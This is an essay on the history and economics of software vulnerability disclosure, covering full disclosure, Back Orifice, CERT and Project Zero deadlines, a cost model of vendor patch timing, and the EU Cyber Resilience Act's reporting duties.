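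### Why a closed circle leaks

Someone who accepts these arguments might still prefer to tell only trustworthy defenders. Levy (2001), in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, attacked a proposal for vendors, security companies and experts to share full details while telling the public only that a flaw existed.

Levy's main objection was that large groups leak. Levy wrote that some employees of the security companies that would join were known to act as attackers as well as defenders. Levy also listed three flaws, two in Unix software and one in Microsoft's, whose details had reached the underground from smaller groups. Levy did not explain how the details of each flaw leaked, but the theft of the Zardoz archive supports the point.

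Someone would also have to choose the group's members. Levy asked whether corporate security staff would qualify and, if so, whether only those at the hundred largest companies or the thousand largest. CERT's Internet Security Alliance charged $2,500 a year for membership, so, Levy wrote, any attacker with a business name, a post office box and a website could buy advance notice. Secrecy also worked poorly for open-source software because anyone can read the source code, so an update reveals the flaw it repairs. Levy assumed that such a group would have to exclude open-source developers.

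This last worry proved justified in October 2026. The makers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, had set a date to release the fix for a flaw known as PHP2Shell. According to Space Rogue, the company Chainguard published software containing the fix more than six hours early, so attackers could have used it to work out the flaw while most users were still waiting. Java4Shell leaked the following month. In 2018, Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, became public six days before the planned date.

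Leaks like these are weaker evidence against closed groups than Levy's examples, because the groups kept the details secret for most of the time they needed. Researchers and vendors had already spent months preparing fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, and Oracle released the Java fixes on the day that Calif announced the leak. Levy's argument is strongest against groups that mean to keep the details from the public indefinitely.

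### Publication as teaching

Schneier credited full disclosure with much of the progress in security research during the 1990s, because people could learn from each other's mistakes. Rauch gave the example of buffer overruns, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. Programmers had once known little about them, but after years of public discussion many knew how to prevent them. Rauch claimed that new exploits of this type had slowed from about ten a week to "a trickle". If so, the slowdown did not last, since Java4Shell and some of the flaws that bikini published are buffer overruns.

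Knowledge of flaws may still have prevented many others, but programmers can learn from a flaw after the vendor has fixed it. Bikini disagreed, telling Poireault that exploits for current software attract more people to the field, and that having to install outdated software to practise on makes it harder for beginners to start. That convenience is small compared with the risk to everyone who uses the software. One defender used the release to write 44 rules for detecting the attacks, and said that attackers were already exploiting the libssh2 flaw.

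### Schneier's limit and the makers of Back Orifice

Schneier did not think these arguments justified every kind of publication. He wanted people who found flaws to give vendors a few weeks' notice before publishing, and he opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control. He also agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was "irresponsible, and possibly criminal". He thought papers and demonstration code helped people design safer systems, but point-and-click tools for script kiddies did a lot of damage.

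L0phtCrack, a program for recovering weak Windows passwords, started as a proof of concept to persuade Microsoft to improve, one of its makers told SecurityWeek. By 2001 it was a commercial product for administrators. Schneier mentioned L0phtCrack and Back Orifice when he admitted that most tools had both good and bad uses. In doubtful cases, he preferred to get information to the people who needed it, even if attackers got it too.

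In his 2001 essay, Schneier considered "handing attack tools to clueless teenagers" part of the problem, but he had been more sympathetic to Back Orifice in August 1999. He wrote then that Microsoft denied threats that researchers explained in academic papers, but took them seriously when somebody released a hacking tool. He was not sure whether the world would have been safer without the program, and he quoted Sir Dystic's prediction that "every 14-year-old who wants to be a hacker will try it".

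Cult of the Dead Cow first justified Back Orifice as a way to make Microsoft pay closer attention to security, as Richtel (1998) reported in the New York Times. A year later, in a press release quoted by Redmond Channel Partner, the group hoped that Back Orifice 2000 would force the company to "finally implement a security model". Its *Morality Alert* compared the group to Prometheus, who stole fire for humanity and was punished for it. The statement's attacks on Microsoft might disqualify the company as a judge of the release, but they could not show that the release did more good than harm.

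The group's members gave a fuller defence in BBC Panorama's *Interview with Deth Veggie and Sir Dystic*, recorded around 2000. Deth Veggie had believed that such a powerful program would force Microsoft to fix the fundamental problems, but said the company had responded with "spin control". Sir Dystic thought Microsoft was obviously never going to fix Windows 95, because that would mean abandoning the whole platform. He cared more that people knew a stranger could take over their computer, so that they could decide not to bank online or not to use Windows 95. He asked whether it was malicious to show that a car had a faulty seat belt. The comparison fits demonstrating a flaw better than releasing a tool that exploits it, since showing that a seat belt fails does not help anyone crash the car.

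Their best evidence was Sir Dystic's claim that antivirus companies started scanning for similar programs only after Back Orifice made the news, although those programs had existed for six months to a year. If he was right, the publicity protected people from tools that were already in use. It is unclear whether getting that publicity required giving the program to everyone, or whether the show at DEF CON and a copy for each antivirus company would have been enough.

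Deth Veggie also said that the group had deliberately left out features that would let Back Orifice copy itself to other machines or change its form to escape detection, because they "didn't want it to be abused too much". Like Schneier, they thought some attack code was too dangerous to publish, though they would publish far more than he would.

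## The case against publishing attack tools

Strangers used Back Orifice to take over the computers of people who had never agreed to take part in a campaign against Microsoft. Marcus Ranum, who had built firewalls and was chief technology officer of the security company Network Flight Recorder, centred his case against publishing attack tools on people like them. In *The Network Police Blotter* (October 2000), his column in the magazine ;login:, he wrote that full disclosure seemed sensible in principle but ignored the third parties, usually average users, who suffered while others tried to improve security. These users did not upgrade their systems or install firewalls, and wanted to be left alone.

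Ranum had heard even experienced professionals say that victims deserved what they got for not installing patches. But patches would have done little to prevent the denial-of-service attacks he mentioned, which hit Yahoo, eBay and other major websites in February 2000. Such attacks can flood even a fully patched site with so much traffic that real visitors cannot get in. According to Lemos (2000), in *Silence the best security policy*, the attackers used tools written by a German hacker known as Mixter.

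Ranum had made the same case more aggressively that July, in a keynote at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. In his slides, *Script Kiddiez Suck* (2000), he equated hacking with amateur terrorism and called for zero tolerance. He compared script kiddies to cockroaches and said that the security analysts who complained about them were also "putting roach food down the hall". In a later version of the talk, *Script Kiddiez Suck: V2.0*, he admitted that most of his message had been lost because of its intensity and the venue.

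### Five claims and Ranum's answers

Ranum answered five arguments for full disclosure in the October column. One was that programmers learn from published bugs. He replied that most attacks relied on kinds of mistakes programmers already knew about. The Morris worm had exploited a buffer overrun in 1988, and twelve years later programmers were still writing them. Weld Pond, a member of L0pht, replied to the keynote in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* Pond agreed that disclosure could not make developers learn from the past, and wanted vendors to have some other incentive not to repeat their mistakes.

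Ranum also disputed the claim that publicity forces vendors to issue patches. He thought that vendors who cared about security would issue them anyway, and that public humiliation was only a "flea-bite" to the rest. He said in the keynote that if a company was covering up a flaw, the finder could tell *The New York Times* or CNN, which would hurt the company just as much.

Pond's experience was different. Microsoft and Lotus had recently fixed flaws within two weeks of L0pht reporting them, while researchers who did not intend to publish told Pond that they got a very different response. If those researchers are right, some vendors hurry only when they expect publicity. But Microsoft and Lotus acted before L0pht had published anything, so Pond's experience supports keeping the threat of publication more than releasing tools.

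Supporters also said that an exploit tool forces users to install the patch. Ranum thought this worked only for the few who were both skilled and careful. He cited a study by Dan Farmer, one of SATAN's authors, that found documented security holes in the web servers of more than 60 per cent of sites. Even a skilled administrator could not watch Bugtraq around the clock. In a note printed with Brian Martin's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000), an editor at ;login: wrote that someone had broken into the editor's home systems within two hours of the publication of an exploit for Kerberos, a login system. A fix arrived within four hours, which was too late.

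Pond conceded that disclosure did not get most users to patch. Ranum suggested that people who insisted on publishing should at least give users two or three weeks' notice to switch the software off, though attackers would also have learned from the notice where to look.

The most serious challenge to Ranum's case was the claim that attackers already know about the flaws. He answered that many of the people who published flaws had gone looking for them in order to publish them, and that the number of attackers who already knew was usually small. Skilled intruders might know a technique, but script kiddies did not until somebody gave it to them. He also thought defenders usually heard about a flaw soon after it began to circulate among hackers, so publication warned them only a little earlier while arming many more attackers.

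The last claim was that defenders need attack tools to test their own systems. Ranum replied that a program could almost always check for a flaw without exploiting it.

### Fewer vandals, stronger attackers

Pond accepted that without full disclosure, fewer script kiddies would deface websites and knock them offline. But Pond expected "something far worse" to replace them: attackers who could find or buy flaws and count on using them for many months. Martin, a security engineer who thought Ranum's side had some good evidence, shared this worry. Martin wrote that hackers treated unpublished exploits like currency, and that those who held them avoided defacing websites because that would draw attention to how they had got in.

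Ranum gave a partial answer in his keynote, saying that script kiddies made so much noise that defenders had trouble noticing the serious attackers. Publication can plausibly make a skilled attacker's secret flaw useless while also making that attacker harder to notice. Pond's warning is also a better argument for getting flaws fixed than for publishing tools, since a private report that led to a patch would remove the same advantage.

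Ranum asked why security was not improving if full disclosure worked, and pointed to CERT's rising count of break-ins. Levy (2000), in *Handling new vulnerabilities discovered by Steve Christey*, replied that the internet had grown faster than the number of incidents, and believed the percentage of vulnerable machines had fallen. McClure and Scambray raised the same objection. The objection is fair because a rising total is a poor measure of the risk to each machine, but it does not show that disclosure lowered that risk.

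Jay Heiser, a columnist who mostly sided with Ranum, complained that neither side had used economics to work out the costs and benefits. In *Full Disclosure? Full Complicity!* (2001), Heiser guessed that full disclosure and complete secrecy were both "terribly costly" and that the best policy was a compromise, which would be hard to find.

### The fix and the recipe

Scott Culp, who had e-mailed Cult of the Dead Cow about Back Orifice in 1998, was running Microsoft's Security Response Center by October 2001. In the previous year, the worms Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda had caused, by his estimate, billions of dollars in damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) blamed the people who wrote the worms, but also the security researchers who, he said, had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting every flaw the worms used.

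Culp argued that administrators did not need such instructions. They could protect a system by installing a patch or changing a setting without knowing how the attack worked, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also argued that the instructions had not frightened people into patching. Vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them.

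The same thing happened with Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003. Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier, but Slammer infected hundreds of thousands of machines in less than 15 minutes, according to eWeek's *When to Shed Light* (2003).

Culp's argument therefore applies even after a patch exists. If many users will stay exposed for a year, a finder who waits for the patch and then publishes an exploit still puts them at risk. Withholding the exploit does not remove that risk. Culp accepted that some worm authors were clever enough to manage without a published exploit, but he wanted to "raise the bar" for novices.

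Culp did not want people to stop discussing flaws. He thought anyone who found one should work privately with the vendor and, once the patch was ready, publish which products had the flaw, what damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. These rules would have allowed Calif to publish the Java4Shell workaround but not to explain the attack.

Gene Spafford of Purdue University, another well-known critic of full disclosure, would have allowed more disclosure. He told Bugtraq in November 1994 that he generally opposed publishing exploit information immediately, especially without a fix, but favoured publishing the details once the flaw was fixed. He also said he would support immediate publication if someone gave him evidence that it did more good.

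Culp compared publishing exploit instructions to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier replied that there really was a fire, because the flaws existed whether or not anyone announced them, and that blaming the person who disclosed one was like imprisoning the first person to see the flames. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to keep a flaw secret, but a weaker one to Culp, who would have let people announce the flaw and objected only to instructions for exploiting it.

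Schneier's better objection was that secrecy works only if vendors use the time it gives them to fix their products. He noticed that Culp had not promised to fix reported bugs promptly. Culp had instead warned that if openness always led to attacks, vendors would "have no choice but to find other ways to protect their customers", and Schneier took this as a threat.

Other researchers protested against Culp's position. One, who used the name HellNbak, urged colleagues to flood every vendor with new bug reports to show what the companies would miss if researchers kept quiet (Webster, 2001, *'White Hat' Hackers Threaten Information Anarchy*). Companies were more receptive. In November 2001, Microsoft and five security companies announced a coalition against full disclosure (Poulsen, 2001, *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*). Its members included @Stake, where Weld Pond worked, and Foundstone,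 McClure and Scambray's company.

### Who should answer for the damage

McClure and Scambray blamed only the people who misused a tool. They wrote that if toolmakers were liable, so was the maker of Ginsu kitchen knives. When a reader of Ranum's column also compared releasing an exploit to selling a knife, Ranum replied in the December 2000 column that it was more like "handing out loaded submachine guns". He said societies regulate guns more strictly than knives because it is easier to kill someone with a gun and because knives have more harmless uses.

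Ranum's comparison can be used to judge a tool by how much easier it makes an attack and what else it is good for. Back Orifice makes attacks much easier, but it has a partial defence in that administrators do need to control machines remotely. Ranum firmly opposed programs of this kind. In October he had begged readers not to write or distribute Trojan horses, and to build something useful, such as a better firewall, if they wanted to show how clever they were. Levy objected that society also needs people who try to break things, because sometimes that is the only way to improve them.

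Ranum accepted that some vendors would not act responsibly unless forced, and wanted the law to hold them accountable if they knowingly sold software that put customers at risk. He opposed UCITA, a proposed US law on software contracts, because he thought it would protect vendors of shoddy products. But he did not think a vendor's negligence entitled anyone to endanger its customers. He wrote that if a brand of tyre failed when it ran over marshmallows, nobody should scatter marshmallows in the streets to make people take the problem seriously.

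In the keynote, Ranum predicted that victims would bring expensive lawsuits against people who wrote attack tools within three years, and that the lawsuits would almost eliminate the "gray area" between legitimate researchers and criminals within five. Goerzen and Coleman describe a very different outcome, in which many hackers from that gray area became trusted employees of companies and governments.

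Levy had also challenged Ranum to name an alternative to full disclosure, and Ranum offered two in the later version of his talk. In one, someone who found a flaw would report it to the vendor and to a neutral third party, which would start a timer of perhaps 25 days. The third party would keep a public score, with black marks for vendors who ignored reports and finders who published early.

Ranum preferred the other alternative, in which software would update itself. Users would no longer have to install patches, the window of exposure would shrink almost to nothing, and announcing a flaw would bring little publicity. He predicted that this would end the dispute within five years. But he warned in December 2000 that vendors might test their products even less if they could send out one patch after another. Much software now updates itself, but people still publish exploits.

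Ranum thought that many finders published for fame or to sell their services. In the later talk he quoted an estimate by Russ Cooper, who moderated another security mailing list, that about seven in ten security alerts were marketing. Cooper's figure was anecdotal, and a selfish motive does not make the information bad, as Schneier wrote. But the motive can affect when and how people publish. More serious flaws get more press, so the finder may gain most from the announcement that endangers users most. Ranum thought the ideal outcome for users was that the vendor fixed the flaw quietly and the finder got nothing. He marked this on his slide as a danger, because a finder with nothing to gain might not cooperate.

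### Hackers who wanted to keep their exploits

Some hackers opposed disclosure but did not want vendors to fix the flaws. The "anti-security" movement, active by 2001, used several of Ranum's arguments. In its statement of purpose, reproduced on ush.it, the movement compared exploits to munitions and blamed Bugtraq for letting children attack unprepared administrators. It also objected to the commercialisation of security.

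An anonymous supporter set out the rules in *Anti security "policy" v0.9*, posted on anti.security.is. Under these rules, hackers were not to tell the world about bugs, and were to share exploits only within a small group they trusted completely. Those who were "serious about security" could tell the vendor, and only the vendor. Everyone else had to tell the vendor only if the exploit leaked. In the policy's normal scenario, the hacker tells neither the public nor the vendor, and the bug "hopefully" survives for many years while doing little or no damage.

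The policy depends on the hackers being as harmless and discreet as they say, and outsiders could not check either claim. In Schneier's model, the policy keeps danger low on any given day, but vendors may never patch the flaw. The statement of purpose also says that prominent groups published exploits only after they had leaked or become obsolete, often months or years after writing them. This claim was meant as a criticism of public forums, but it supports the full disclosure side's argument that some attackers know about flaws long before vendors do.

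The name reappeared in July 2009, when a person or group called the Anti-sec Movement apparently replaced pictures on the image-hosting site ImageShack with a manifesto against full disclosure. WeLiveSecurity's *Orwell double think and anti sec* (2009) called it "a bizarre little story". The movement said full disclosure harmed ordinary people, but whoever replaced the pictures had tampered with a site those people used.

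### No More Free Bugs

At the CanSecWest conference in March 2009, researchers Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign reading "NO MORE FREE BUGS" during a talk by Charlie Miller, according to SC Media's *Software bug researchers hunt green*. All three wanted vendors to pay for flaws that researchers had been reporting for free.

TippingPoint and VeriSign's iDefense already bought flaws, so researchers could put a price on their work. Miller told a reporter that an Internet Explorer 8 flaw used to win a $5,000 prize at the conference could easily have sold for $50,000. Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors* also gives Dai Zovi's reasons. He said researchers who reported flaws risked threats, lawsuits or even prison, and had no protection as whistle-blowers. He also argued that vendors who relied on free reports were failing their paying customers by spending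 too little on finding flaws themselves.

mh (2009), in *Like deja-vu (all over again)*, a post on the blog of the security company SensePost, saw the old anti-security sentiment in the campaign. Miller rejected the comparison. Miller (2009), in *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, said that he was "all for responsible disclosure" but wanted vendors to reward the people who did it. More people would then look for flaws and report them, and the public would be safer. This answers the problem that Ranum had marked on his slide, since a paid finder has a reason to report a flaw privately.

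The problem with the plan was that flaws would go unreported until vendors agreed to pay. Julien Tinnes, another researcher, had no objection to selling flaws but could not see how the public would benefit if everybody stopped reporting them for free. Miller replied that attackers would then exploit more flaws and vendors would suffer for it, though he admitted that the plan might not work. Users would suffer too, and they had no more say in this than in the release of an attack tool, so Ranum's objection to full disclosure also applies to a reporting strike.

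Joanna Rutkowska (2009), replying in the same discussion, saw no reason why vendors would start paying, or even care, if the reports stopped. Many vendors did eventually pay for reported flaws through bug bounty programmes, which Goerzen and Coleman credit hackers with helping to pioneer.

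## The case for private notice with a deadline

A bounty gives a finder a reason to report a flaw privately, but it does not oblige the vendor to fix the flaw by a set date. Coordinated disclosure usually adds a deadline, after which the finder publishes the details even if there is no patch.

Supporters of private notice with a deadline think that the threat of publication is enough to get most vendors to act, and that the threat does little harm if nobody has to carry it out. A vendor that patches in time avoids embarrassment, and attackers get no details before users can install the fix. The finder also keeps leverage over the vendor, which Richard Hamilton pointed out is lost when someone publishes immediately.

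A deadline works only if the vendor believes the finder will publish. A finder who reaches the last day without a patch knows that publishing will put users at risk, and will be tempted to wait another week. A vendor that expects this can ignore the deadline. Someone who reports a single flaw loses little by giving way, but an organisation that reports hundreds shows every other vendor that its deadlines are negotiable. This is a good reason to announce a policy in advance and apply it to everyone.

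### The first published rules

Rain Forest Puppy, a hacker and security consultant, wrote one of the earliest such policies, RFPolicy, in 2000. The second version, released later that year, gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. The finder could publish if the vendor did not answer, or if it later went five working days without contact. A vendor that kept in touch could get more time if it had good reasons for needing it. Rain Forest Puppy promised to follow the policy "in all future security disclosures", according to *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue*, a critique on the website Attrition.org.

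CERT had long waited for a fix before publishing anything, but in October 2000 it set a deadline. Under its new policy, it would publish reported flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the fix required changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT would tell vendors its publication plans beforehand, and they could negotiate another date.

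CERT still refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, they harmed far more people than they helped. It defended the deadline partly on the grounds that researchers who saw no responsible way to get a flaw published often felt they had to publish it themselves to coerce the vendor. It rejected a limit of 30 or 15 days because 45 days was already hard for a large organisation to meet. Allan Paller, research director of a security training institute, objected in Government Technology that the "bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still set a 45-day limit in 2026.

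Microsoft's coalition of November 2001 chose 30 days for a different purpose. *Cracking Down on Hackers* (Fisher, 2001) reported that members would withhold the details of a new flaw during that time. The critique on Attrition.org called this an "after-patch blackout", because the 30 days began only once the vendor had finished the patch. The blackout gave users a month to install the patch before anyone explained the attack, which was Culp's main concern, but it did not push the vendor to work faster.

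The coalition became the Organization for Internet Safety, which published its guidelines in July 2003. Earlier, when the group asked on Bugtraq for comments on the draft, several researchers attacked it and urged others not to adopt it. Many suspected that the group wanted to turn its guidelines into law, according to eWeek's *OIS Fights Internet Danger*.

Part of the quarrel was about the phrase "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Microsoft proposed the more neutral "coordinated" in 2010. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives the definition of "responsible disclosure" that most vendors used, in which the finder tells only the vendor until there is a patch. That definition has no deadline, so the vendor decides when the public learns of the flaw.

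### How a vendor chooses a patch date

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treated the deadline as a problem in economics. In simplified form, a vendor in their model chooses the patch time t that minimises

C(t) + λL(t)

Here C(t) is the cost of producing a patch by time t, L(t) is the customers' total loss from attacks, and λ is the share of that loss that the vendor bears, for example through lost sales. C falls as t grows because producing a patch faster costs more, while L rises. Because λ is usually less than 1, vendors tend to patch later than would be best for everyone. An organisation such as CERT cannot change λ, but it can change L by deciding when to publish.

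To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a patch finished in t days costs the vendor $3,600,000/t, so a 60-day patch costs $60,000 and a 30-day patch costs $120,000. Customers lose $4,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $16,000 a day once it is public, and the vendor loses a quarter as much. All customers install the patch on the day it comes out, so their losses stop then.

With no deadline, the vendor minimises 3,600,000/t + 1,000t. Waiting one more day saves it about 3,600,000/t² in patching costs and adds $1,000 to the losses it bears. The two amounts are equal when t² = 3,600, so the vendor patches on day 60 and customers lose $240,000.

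If the finder publishes immediately, the vendor bears a loss of $4,000 a day, so t² = 900 and the patch arrives on day 30. Customers are exposed for half as long but lose four times as much each day, for a total of $480,000. With this cost curve, immediate publication causes a larger total loss than secrecy whenever it raises the daily loss, whatever the other numbers are. The result would be different for a vendor that would never patch without publicity, which is how supporters of full disclosure describe many vendors.

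A 45-day deadline keeps the daily loss low while putting some pressure on the vendor. On day 45, waiting one more day would save the vendor about $1,800 in patching costs. Before the deadline, a day's delay costs it only $1,000 in felt losses, so it has no reason to finish early. After the deadline, a day's delay would cost it $4,000, which is more than it would save. It therefore patches on day 45, and customers lose $180,000.

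A 30-day deadline would reduce customers' losses further, to $120,000. But with a 15-day deadline they would lose $300,000, more than with no deadline, because the vendor would still take 30 days to fix the flaw and it would be public for the last 15.

### When attackers already know

The ranking depends on the assumption that publication makes the flaw four times as dangerous. If enough attackers already know about the flaw, customers lose $16,000 a day from the start. A vendor that feels its quarter of those losses will then patch on day 30 and customers will lose $480,000 under any of these policies, so publication neither adds to the harm nor reduces it.

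A vendor may not notice the attacks, however, because victims often cannot tell how someone broke in. Suppose that it goes on behaving as if customers were losing only $4,000 a day until the flaw becomes public. The patch dates stay the same, but the losses are very different:

| Policy | Patch | Loss if attackers do not know | Loss if attackers know and the vendor does not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
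| No deadline | Day 60 | $240,000 | $960,000 |
| 45-day deadline | Day 45 | $180,000 | $720,000 |
| 30-day deadline | Day 30 | $120,000 | $480,000 |
| Immediate publication | Day 30 | $480,000 | $480,000 |

If attackers already know about the flaw, immediate publication costs customers $240,000 less than the 45-day deadline. A finder rarely knows whether they do. If p is the probability that they do, customers can expect to lose $180,000 + $540,000p under the 45-day deadline, against $480,000 with immediate publication. Publishing at once is therefore better when p exceeds about 56 per cent, so the choice depends heavily on how often attackers and researchers find the same flaw.

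The 30-day deadline never does worse than immediate publication in this example, because publicity cannot make this vendor patch before day 30. A finder who grows more worried that attackers know about a flaw can shorten the deadline instead of publishing immediately. The example leaves out that publishing early lets some users protect themselves before there is a patch.

### Google's shrinking deadline

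Google has recently made almost the same argument for shortening its own deadline. In 2014 it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft complained in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that Google had refused a request to wait. In February Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

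Google kept adjusting the rule. In 2020 it tried publishing on day 90 regardless of when the vendor had patched. By then vendors were fixing 97.7 per cent of its reports by the deadline, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*. In 2021 Google went back to rewarding prompt vendors, and withheld the details for 30 days after any patch that met the deadline, a policy that became known as "90+30" (Willis, 2021).

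Four years later the team started a trial in which it also announced, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire (Willis 2025). Customers could then ask the vendor what it was doing about the flaw. Like the advance notice Ranum had suggested, the announcement also showed attackers which product to examine, though it didn't describe the flaw. Schneier (2025) had "mixed feelings" about it in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*.

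The largest change came on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not there is a patch. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attributed the change to AI. Language models have made attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the private period (a higher p in the example above). The models can also work out an exploit from a patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another 30 days gives users "a false sense of secrecy".

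The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each flaw. It therefore wanted a rule that both sides could automate.

Under the new rule, the sooner a vendor patches a flaw, the longer its users have to install the patch before the details come out. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave the example of one vendor that patched on day 47, with the flaw's details published on day 77, and another that patched on day 83, with details published on day 113. Both vendors' users had 30 days to install the patch. The new policy would publish both sets of details on day 90, leaving the first vendor's users 43 days and the second vendor's users seven. From 2028, however, both flaws would be public well before they were patched.

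Vendors told Google that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also warned that staff might fix Google's reports before more serious ones from others, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. For these reasons, Google shortened the deadline in stages. This helps with the first problem and perhaps the last, but a vendor with a fixed number of engineers will still have to choose between a report with a 30-day deadline and a more serious one with no deadline.

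Google also decided against giving vendors more time for less serious flaws, arguing that severity does not affect whether attackers will find a flaw. But expected loss depends on harm as well as likelihood, so in Arora and colleagues' terms a minor flaw would justify a longer deadline. Ignoring severity matters less for Project Zero, which reports only flaws with a substantial impact, than it would for an organisation that copied the rule and reported minor flaws too.

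A few exceptions remain. The team will publish early if the vendor asks, and may do so if someone else has already made the details public. Flaws that attackers are already using come under a separate Google policy; Project Zero's earlier rule gave vendors seven days for these. The team has occasionally allowed more time for hardware flaws, such as Spectre and Meltdown, and will continue to do so.

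### A legal duty to report

No law requires a finder to set these deadlines or a vendor to meet them. The European Union has made private notice a legal duty in some cases, but the duty falls on the manufacturer. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices, to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting.

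ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the reporting timetable. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available. The same timetable applies to severe security incidents, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

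The report goes to a national incident response team, usually in the EU country where the manufacturer has its main base, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. It can delay forwarding the report in exceptional circumstances, under conditions the Commission set out in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, but ENISA adds the flaw to the public European database only once a remedy exists and the manufacturer agrees, according to the legal text on Springlex (2024).

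This is much weaker pressure than Google's. The reporting timetable sets no deadline for a patch, since the 14 days begin only when there is one, and nobody threatens to publish the details. The duty also does not apply to a flaw that a researcher has reported but nobody has exploited. But a manufacturer that knows about attacks on its customers can no longer lawfully keep this from the authorities.

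The duty also covers products that the manufacturer no longer supports, and a customer's complaint or a news story can start the 24-hour reporting period, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. However, manufacturers do not have to search their old products for attacks. Organisations that look after open-source software have until 11 December 2027 to comply, according to Markovic's (2026) *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. For now, companies must type each report into a web form, and the platform does not yet accept voluntary reports of other flaws.

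### Objections from both sides

Critics rightly call deadlines arbitrary. CERT chose 45 days and Google chose 90 for similar kinds of flaw, and neither based its figure on measured losses. Repairs can take anywhere from an afternoon to months of work by several companies. Microsoft could reasonably ask in 2015 what users gained from learning about a flaw two days before the patch.

If they gained anything, it was a more believable deadline the next time. An organisation that judges every case on its merits gives each vendor a reason to argue that its own case is special. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer private period does not always lead to a better patch. A fixed deadline can still be badly wrong, as the 15-day deadline in the example shows, but being arbitrary does not by itself make it wrong.

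Levy's objection that closed groups leak also applies to the private period. Even without a leak, the vendor's staff, the coordinator and other affected companies can use their knowledge to protect themselves before ordinary users hear of the flaw. Under the EU's reporting system, national authorities also learn of flaws early. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), an article from an unofficial guide to the law, called the resulting collection of unfixed flaws "an extraordinary target". Each of those flaws is already known to some attackers, but someone who stole the collection could learn many at once.

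Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007) found in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* that giving selected users an early warning does not always reduce society's total loss. The same problem arises today when AI companies give selected organisations early access to models that find flaws.

Their model also casts doubt on the main argument for deadlines. They found that a deadline does not always push the vendor to produce a patch, and that a vendor with no time limit may sometimes produce one. The invented example shows how this might happen if the vendor can abandon the product at a cost of $140,000. Including the losses it bears, patching costs the vendor $120,000 with no deadline and $125,000 with a 45-day deadline, so it patches in both cases. Under the 30-day deadline, which looked best for customers, patching would cost $150,000,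 so it abandons the product.

Flaws that several vendors share are even harder to handle. Cavusoglu and colleagues found that even the best deadline cannot ensure that every vendor will release a patch, and publication then exposes the customers of those that have not. The sendmail flaw of 1993 would have posed this problem.

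## Does publication make vendors fix their products?

A deadline is worth setting only if vendors respond to publicity. In November 1994 a Bugtraq subscriber wrote that the biggest advantage of full disclosure was that it got people "off their butts" and produced a good patch sooner. Gene Spafford replied that he had "yet to see evidence of this". He said that, from what staff at various computer companies had told him, the only effect was that they sometimes released fixes with less testing. He asked for verifiable evidence that full disclosure led to good patches sooner, and said he would consider the idea wishful thinking until somebody produced some.

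Another subscriber, der Mouse, objected that vendors' employees were bound to give a one-sided account. But der Mouse offered no evidence either, and thought the question hardly mattered. One of der Mouse's machines ran NetBSD, a free system with no vendor, and the other ran an old release because there was no money to upgrade. Der Mouse wanted the details of flaws in order to fix them without waiting for anybody. That is a good reason to inform people who maintain their own software, even if no vendor ever reacts.

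By early December the list had a thread called "Full Disclosure works, here's proof". In one reply Randy Bias, a system administrator, wrote that fixing old bugs introduces new ones, and that installing an unneeded patch was unwise. If many administrators agreed, a hurried patch could be less useful than a slower one.

Supporters of publication make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that vendors will patch a flaw sooner if the public knows about it. The second is that vendors that expect publicity will build safer products in the first place.

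### How much sooner vendors patch

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) tested the first claim in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They followed 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003. A vulnerability often affected several vendors, so the data contained 1,429 vendor-vulnerability pairs.

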